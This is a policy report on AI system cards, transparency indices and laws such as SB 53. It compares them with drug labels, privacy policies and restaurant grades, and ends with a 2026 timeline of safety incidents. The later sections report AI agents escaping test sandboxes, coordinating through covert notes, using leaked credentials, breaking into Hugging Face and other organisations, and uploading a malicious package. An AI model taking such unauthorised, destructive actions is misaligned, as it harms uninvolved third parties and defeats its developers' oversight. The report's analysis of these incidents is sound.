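*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded open models on the Hugging Face website and found a card of some kind for 498 of them. Only 376 had any safety-specific information. The most popular of these models were no better documented than the others.

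The gaps are larger for agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, whose researchers used public information and correspondence with developers to answer 45 questions about each of 30 leading agents. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there were no results from outside testers for 23.

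Developers often publish a card for the model but nothing about the agent they build on it. Leon Staufer, who led the latest update, objects that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The file deletions in July 2026, for example, were most common when users had turned on full-access mode. However, Codex is one of the four agents with a card, so its card evidently didn't prevent them.

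Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, checked whether each of 14 popular image and video generators had a public card, and whether the card reported any evaluation concerning children, sexual content or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Nine of the generators had a card. Three of those cards covered sexual content, and only two, both for versions of OpenAI's Sora, covered children and CSAM. Midjourney, Pika, Luma, Runway's Gen 4.5 and xAI's Grok Imagine had no card. In January 2026, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

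A generator without a card may still have safeguards, as Kale and colleagues point out. Generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even to test a model, so developers either test related but legal requests or avoid the subject. A detailed card might also show offenders which generators are easiest to misuse. But a parent or school comparing these products would have found nothing about child safety for 12 of the 14.

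The other two surveys assign scores, and their scores for xAI differ widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives it about 80%, among the highest for any company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives it 14 out of 100, tied for last place.

For the first survey, software searches the web for documentation on each of 50 models. Three language models rate each topic as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority rating counts. Safety evaluations and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks make up 45% of the total score. Topics such as hallucinations, deception and child safety are worth four points each per model, so the 50 models could earn 200 points on each topic. The models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

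Some of the weights are odd. A model's red-teaming results are worth one point, the same as the name of its developer. The paper also refers to 23 subsections, but its table lists 36.

Wan and colleagues rate companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Only 30 concern the model itself, including its risks. Another 34 cover the data, computing power and labour that went into it, and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company that publishes safety tests but is secretive about its data and customers will therefore do much better in the first survey than in the second.

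The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including xAI. But six companies scored in both years got lower scores in 2025, and some disclosures disappeared. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

Both scores measure how much a company discloses, not how safe its model is. A company that thoroughly describes its tests and reports that attackers broke through its model's safeguards in 60% of attempts should get full marks, while a company with a much safer model and no report would get none. The organizers of these surveys also don't check whether the reported results are true. IBM's 95, the highest score in the transparency index's history, is evidence that the company is unusually open, but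 not that its model is safe.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of companies under the same control.

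Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the same time as it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

In their transparency reports, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. They must publish the framework, review it every year, and explain any significant change within 30 days. A system card that includes the required information counts as a transparency report.

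Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Bias, poor health advice and most lost files fall outside this definition, so much of what ordinary users would find useful in the GPT-5.6 card is still voluntary.

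Developers can redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This rule offers limited protection because large developers have to publish only summaries of their assessments, and a company can leave an embarrassing result out of a summary without redacting anything.

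The main protection against that is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time. These rules probably wouldn't cover Anthropic's overly positive summary of how it had fixed Fable 5's answers about self-harm, because the summary had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

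The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That amount is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Smaller developers must also publish reports, but they face no fine under SB 53 for failing to, because the penalty section covers only large developers.

### Would it have prevented the missing cards?

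SB 53 would probably have required xAI to publish something on the day it released Grok 4. The law's definitions make it less clear whether the same would have been true of the other two releases.

Under the law, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have had a weak argument that its experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this exception, because the general public was using the model.

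The law's threshold for training compute would have kept OpenAI from using its own definition of "frontier" for GPT-4.1. But outsiders often can't check whether a model meets the threshold, because many companies keep their training compute secret. Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modified model needs a new report. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

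### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the watchdog said this rating required extra protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

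OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and doesn't seem to have announced any action on the complaint since.

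SB 53 holds a company to its own rules, so vague rules are harder to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, since a company only has to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. But the accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a card to compare with it.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell California. According to KQED, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

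It is unclear whether an incident like the one in OpenAI's test is reportable under the law. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no injury or damage results. The law excludes tests designed to bring out that deception, but OpenAI's was a test of hacking ability, so the exclusion may not apply. A court might still decide that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception. Developers send these reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and don't have to tell the public.

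In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who said the change could burden smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The proposal would address a gap in SB 53, which ties public reports to a model's release, because the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

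California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Those legal grounds are much older and broader than SB 53. California doesn't seem to have collected any penalty under SB 53 itself by early December.

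California's SB 53 does not require large developers to undergo annual audits, though a 2025 analysis by a State Assembly committee describes a version of the bill that would have required them from 2030. The law does require developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a report saying that none took part would meet that duty. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

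### The EU's Code and New York's RAISE Act

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

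The safety chapter covers the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include anything trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They send a full report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report includes the company's reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable and any reports from outside evaluators.

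The public gets much less than officials do. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. Officials can therefore, in principle, see evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would never put in a system card, but the public has to trust them to read it carefully and act on it.

In the transparency index, companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This doesn't show that the Code made them more open, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

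New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

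| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In use since 2025; the Commission has been able to fine companies under the AI Act since August 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who gets the safety results | The public, in summary | The AI Office, in full; the public gets a summary in some cases | The public, in summary |
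| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (for breaking the Act) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ greatly. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. But the Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, and it doesn't seem to have used it against a developer of general-purpose models yet.

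### Whom the reports are for

California's legislators wrote that they wanted to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. In practice, the law mainly serves officials and the experts who advise them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks so that policymakers can write better rules later. The law also helps watchdogs, journalists and rival researchers, who can hold a company to its published framework.

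The European report is even more clearly meant for regulators. The AI Act also requires developers to publish a separate summary of their training data. This is the closest thing to a document for general readers, but it is mainly useful to people such as authors who want to know whether a company has used their work. In New York, the main readers will be the new state office and the same kinds of experts as in California.

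Of the four tests of disclosure, SB 53 helps most with the first, because developers must publish their reports "clearly and conspicuously". It helps somewhat with the third by banning misleading statements, and very little with the fourth, although the required contact mechanism would give a worried user somewhere to write. It does nothing for the second, whether readers can understand the report. None of the three laws requires a version of the safety results that a non-expert could follow, and a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a few dense paragraphs of threshold names and test scores.

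SB 53 requires plain language in one place, the report of a critical safety incident, which must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. These reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't demand to see them. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

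The 2023 and 2024 editions of the transparency index gave companies credit for describing their models' risks in terms laypeople could understand. None of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition covers this.

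## What drug labels, privacy policies and restaurant grades show about disclosure

Legislators relied on disclosure for loans, surgery, pawnshops and much else long before they applied it to AI. Researchers have measured how well it works for prescription drugs, privacy policies and restaurant hygiene, which are easier to study than AI.

### Two theories of disclosure

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that compulsory disclosure usually fails. Typically, the law requires an expert, such as a lender or a doctor, to give a standard set of facts to someone facing an unfamiliar choice. They argue that this works only if a long series of unlikely steps all succeed. Legislators have to pick the right facts, the expert has to present them properly, and the recipient has to find the time to read, understand and use them. They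 think the costs generally exceed the benefits, and that disclosure rules can also crowd out better regulation.

They accept that information can help people make decisions, but they object to the standard statement that a law forces on everyone. A few years later, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

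Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, are more hopeful. After studying 18 disclosure policies, they agree that the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who receive it. But they think a policy can succeed if it provides accurate information, closes the loopholes that companies find and meets the needs of ordinary citizens. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, said the most important condition is that the information be "embedded", meaning that the public and the companies use it in their everyday decisions. Their favourite example is the hygiene grade in a restaurant window, which people see as they decide where to eat.

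Both theories predict that a long, dense document will fail if companies hand it to busy people. They differ mainly on whether better design can make disclosure work often enough to be worth requiring.

### The Drug Facts Box

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reviews behind its approval of new drugs. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, say these reviews contain what patients and doctors need to know, but typically run to hundreds of pages and are poorly organised. Advertisements are short, but in one of the two doctors' earlier studies, only 13% of magazine advertisements for drugs gave any figures on benefits. Lipitor was advertised as cutting the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years, the risk was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it.

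The Drug Facts Box puts the main results for people who took a drug and people who didn't in a one-page table, so a patient can weigh the drug's benefits against its harms. The box for Abilify, as an extra treatment for depression, shows that an additional 11% of patients got clearly better compared with a placebo. An additional 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness that the drug's advertisement lists alongside headaches and nausea.

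Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box in 2009. The participants were adults aged 35 to 70, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. Everyone saw printed advertisements for two drugs with invented names and real trial results. One group's advertisements came with boxes, and the other group's with the usual page of small print. The table combines the results Schwartz and Woloshin report with those in Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

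| Trial | What participants did | With the box | With the usual small print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn drugs (231 people) | Recognised that one drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Heartburn drugs (231 people) | Chose the better drug | 68% | 31% |
| Heart drugs (219 people) | Knew how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

These differences are very large. Without the box, 65% of people in the heart trial overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. The box improved people's understanding more than their choices, and nearly a third of those who had it still didn't pick the better heartburn drug.

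However, the comparison favored the box. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a 2020 trial report, points out that most studies of such boxes gave the control group different information. The usual small print rarely includes figures on benefits, so the control group could hardly have known the answers. The 2009 trials are good evidence that ordinary people can use numbers when they get them. But the trials can't show how much the table format helped. Participants also replied by post, so they could presumably look at the page while answering. Schwartz and Woloshin later declared that they had co-founded a company, Informulary, and owned shares in it.

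Their later trials, each with 2,944 people, tested individual features of the box. When it included a short explanation about the safety of new drugs, 53% of people chose an older, equally effective drug over a newly approved one, compared with 34% without the explanation. Percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages with frequencies, so a box doesn't need to add "3 out of 10" to every "30%".

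The FDA was slow to act on this evidence. Its advisers unanimously recommended the box, and Congress told the agency to consider it, but the FDA said it needed another three to five years to study the question. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a review that Woloshin co-wrote, reports that the guides patients get at the pharmacy still focus on harms and often omit benefits.

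### A first-born child for a social network account

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's post about the experiment on a consumer law blog. The paper's title, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, refers to the claim to have read and agreed to the terms.

Of the 543 students, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" button. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read at an average adult speed, but the students who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All the students saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

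Clauses in the documents allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Users without children had until 2050 to do so. About 98% of the students missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms. If both percentages apply to the whole group, about 38 students refused the terms but only about 11 noticed the clauses, so most of those who refused must have had another reason.

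Older people did much the same as the students, so the result may not be due to students being unusually careless. When Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 or over, 77.6% skipped the policy. Joining a social network may still not seem important enough to justify half an hour's reading. According to the full headline of Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, the terms obliged users to provide a kidney or an eyeball.

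Shorter documents would probably help, since students who felt overloaded with information spent less time on the terms. But Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy regulator, argued that length and complexity are not the whole problem. Most participants praised the quick-join button because they wanted to see their friends, and one called the policies "a hassle". As a partial answer, Obar suggested that intermediaries could help people with privacy as support services help them with taxes. Canadians cope with complicated tax returns every year because they have to file them and because those services exist.

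### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to film dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results on a card in the window, usually as a letter grade. The rule took effect in January 1998, although some cities in the county adopted it later. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results.

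*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reports that after restaurants began posting hygiene grades, inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. An A brought a restaurant about 5% more revenue than a B would have, whereas revenue had not responded to inspection scores before grades were posted.

The fall in admissions made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that in 61% of the local debates it identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in admissions. Ho and colleagues had planned to build on the finding in their own trial near Seattle, and went back to the Los Angeles data to prepare.

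Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data going back to 1983 and reports of salmonella going back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. When the restaurant grades appeared, illness was already falling across the region, including in Orange County, which had no grades.

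| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found almost the same apparent effect.

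Ho and colleagues also found a problem in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. Outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-related illness were falling while admissions for these other illnesses were rising, but the model assumed that the two moved together. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles only with its neighbours, the estimated effect changed from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 2%, which is statistically no different from zero.

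Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply in the same journal. They accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt that the grade cards caused the drop in illness. Across a region of more than 55,000 square miles, illness fell just as much and just as immediately outside Los Angeles. Inspectors in Los Angeles had to visit more than 20,000 restaurants before each could get a card, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread slowly. The outbreak explains the drop much better than the cards do.

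Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the effect on diners still stands, but the effect on hygiene is less certain. Jin and Leslie knew that scores might have risen because inspectors had become more generous, and they used the fall in illness to argue against this. Without that evidence, higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner.

Other evidence suggests the worry about inspectors is reasonable. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Even the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, acknowledges some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time.

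### How the theories fare

The privacy experiments strongly support Ben-Shahar and Schneider. The experiments also fit the other theory, because a privacy policy interrupts what people are doing and gives them nothing to compare.

The Drug Facts Box is the best evidence against the claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed", because changing the content and format greatly improved what people understood. But that evidence comes from a survey, and the law has never required the box. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly reply that disclosure still failed because regulators did not mandate the better format.

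Restaurant grades used to be the strongest example for Fung, Graham and Weil. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the Los Angeles system an "emblem of simplification", though by 2014 they doubted the 20% figure. The grades are still evidence that people will use simple, well-placed information, but not that using it makes them healthier.

Putting the information where people make the decision does seem to matter. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one.

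Fung, Graham and Weil's theory is the better guide overall because it explains the difference between the grades and the privacy policies. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, also accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that success is rare and easy to overestimate. Nobody re-examined the most celebrated example for nearly 15 years.

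### What a system card lacks

The successful disclosures give readers a few numbers and a comparison, come from a source they have reason to trust, and bear on a decision they are about to make. A typical system card does badly on most of these points.

| Condition | Drug Facts Box | Privacy policy | Restaurant grade | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few numbers | One page with a small table | About 8,000 words in the NameDrop experiment | One letter | About 30,700 words on average |
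| A comparison | The same illness with and without the drug | None | The restaurant next door | Mostly the company's own older models |
| A decision at hand | Which drug to ask a doctor about | Whether to join, which most people have already decided | Whether to eat here | Usually none |
| A trusted source | Figures from the FDA's reviews | The company | County inspectors | The company, with some outside testers |

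In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, wrote that AI disclosures put "a heavy burden on consumers and users", as dense privacy policies do, because every company writes them differently. It added that readers can't easily tell whether a company is withholding information or doesn't have it. For example, Meta listed the sources of the training data for its first Llama model, but for Llama 2 it described only a new mix of publicly available data.

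The agency suggested standard formats, including something like a nutrition label, with versions at several levels of detail. It also suggested that the government could help people find the documents, as it does for company accounts through the EDGAR database.

The comparison with privacy policies is fair for ordinary users, since the average system card is nearly four times as long as the policy that three-quarters of the students skipped. It is a little unfair otherwise, because nobody has to agree to a system card before using a chatbot, so people who skip it aren't accepting terms they haven't read. Experts also read the cards closely, as Anthropic learned when they found its hidden safeguard within hours.

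For some decisions, companies could meet all four conditions. Before a developer switches a coding agent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a box in the software could show how many serious unauthorised actions each model takes per million turns. If press reports read OpenAI's chart correctly, the figures were about 30 for GPT-5.5 and 190 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester would have to confirm them, since OpenAI measured them on private conversations.

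### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug trials count heart attacks and health departments count salmonella cases, but AI companies have no agreed measure of harm to put in a table. Nobody knows how to convert a score of 55.5% on a virology test into a number of people hurt. The equivalent of the "without the drug" column is also hard to fill in. Under its framework, OpenAI assesses how much a model adds to the tools of 2021, but it has no comparison group of would-be attackers using only those tools. A box like the one for drugs would be much more practical for a narrow use such as health advice, where doctors could count the errors.

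AI products also change faster than drugs. FDA reviewers may spend up to a year on a drug, and the pill stays the same after they approve it. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in less than three months, and companies can adjust a model's safeguards at any time. Researchers could test the format of an AI label once and reuse it, but someone would have to keep updating the measurements in it. Drug information can go out of date too. According to Wang and colleagues, later trials found no benefit for about a quarter of the cancer uses that the FDA approved through its accelerated route between 2012 and 2020. But the FDA can make companies run further trials and can withdraw approval.

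The most important difference between these disclosures and system cards is who bears the risk. A patient who reads a Drug Facts Box and a diner who avoids a restaurant with a C grade are making decisions about their own health. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Hugging Face didn't choose to take part in OpenAI's test. Better labels for customers would do very little for these victims.

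Diners reward clean restaurants, which gives owners a reason to clean their kitchens. With AI models, customers' choices could even reward higher risk. A business that reads that a model is rated "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity may take the rating as a sign that the model is good at programming, and buy it for that reason.

Disclosure may still protect people who never read it, by changing how the company behaves. In *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), legal scholars describe interviews with people who work in mutual funds. They conclude that having to write, publish and update accurate documents brings in lawyers and professional standards, which shape how the funds design and manage their products, whether or not investors read the documents.

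The same could happen in AI. A company that has to publish a summary of its tests for dangerous capabilities has to run some tests, and staff worried about a result have a reason to insist on fixing the problem before release. But the mutual fund evidence is what professionals say about their own industry, and funds work under securities laws that are much older and more detailed than SB 53.

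## How the public heard about AI risk in autumn 2026

Between mid-July and early October 2026, five stories about AI safety reached many people who had never opened a system card, and none of the stories was first made public in one.

| Date | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data | Hugging Face |
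| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, accused the leading companies of putting the race ahead of safety | Coxon, on X |
| 28 September | OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal |
| 3 October | David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned | Robinson, in The Atlantic |

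A company writes most of a system card before it releases the model, so the card can't report accidents that come later. But the cards might still have prepared a careful reader for the kind of accident that happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running in July, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck found a way to leave notes for one another in a program that stored software packages. They used the same program to reach the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

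Hugging Face, the victim, was first to tell the public about the breach, on 16 July. As Willison points out, it still didn't know which language model had attacked it. OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. Its security alert came on 19 July, and it made the connection on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

That was quick, but OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

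The GPT-5.6 card gave readers some preparation for the news. OpenAI published the preview version on 26 June, the same day agents gained administrator access to the package store. Its examples of Sol overstepping instructions included the case of the copied login credentials. In July, agents used 14 Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online.

A reader would have had to guess the rest. The examples in the card involved one agent working for one member of OpenAI's staff, and any damage stayed inside the company. In July, agents with separate tasks worked together, and another company suffered. The internal model behind most of the attack had no card, because companies write cards for models they release. (Sol agents played a smaller part, copying some private test data into a public dataset.)

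OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is good news for ChatGPT users, but the danger in July came from testing, which system cards mostly treat as a source of evidence and rarely as a hazard.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted the breach, and cited it as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. OpenAI's account of overeager agents had been public for almost four weeks by then, but an accident with a named victim probably moves legislators more than an anecdote on page 19.

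### Claude's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure of its accident prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test and broken into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the incidents went back to April. Anthropic seems to have gone months without noticing them.

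On 9 September, less than six weeks after its first explanation, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its original search had missed. It also retracted part of that explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thought that Claude had explained away good evidence that the internet was real, and that the company had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote.

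The worst case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later restarted the model from points partway through the episode and added stronger hints that the environment was real. Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

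On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the model had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic says its earlier cards described milder forms of this behaviour. In one example, Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business test, although it had previously called the practice unethical. In another, Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for users' credentials.

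The price-fixing case is similar, since there too the model argued itself into doing something it had reason to avoid. But hardly anyone who read about price-fixing in a simulated business would have predicted malicious software in a public library. Anthropic didn't either, and it acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It is now setting up a regular process, separate from the cards, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. That seems right, because much of what the public needed to hear this summer came out months after the relevant release.

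### A resignation and a cancelled launch

Coxon had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years. On 8 September, he wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. PBS and Fortune (2026) published almost the same text about his post, and both linked it to the summer's break-ins. Many readers would therefore have seen his warning alongside the strongest evidence for it.

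Coxon's charge was about the companies' priorities, so no system card could have confirmed or refuted it. A card can show that a company ran a test, and sometimes that it delayed a launch because of the result, but it can't show what the staff would have done with another month.

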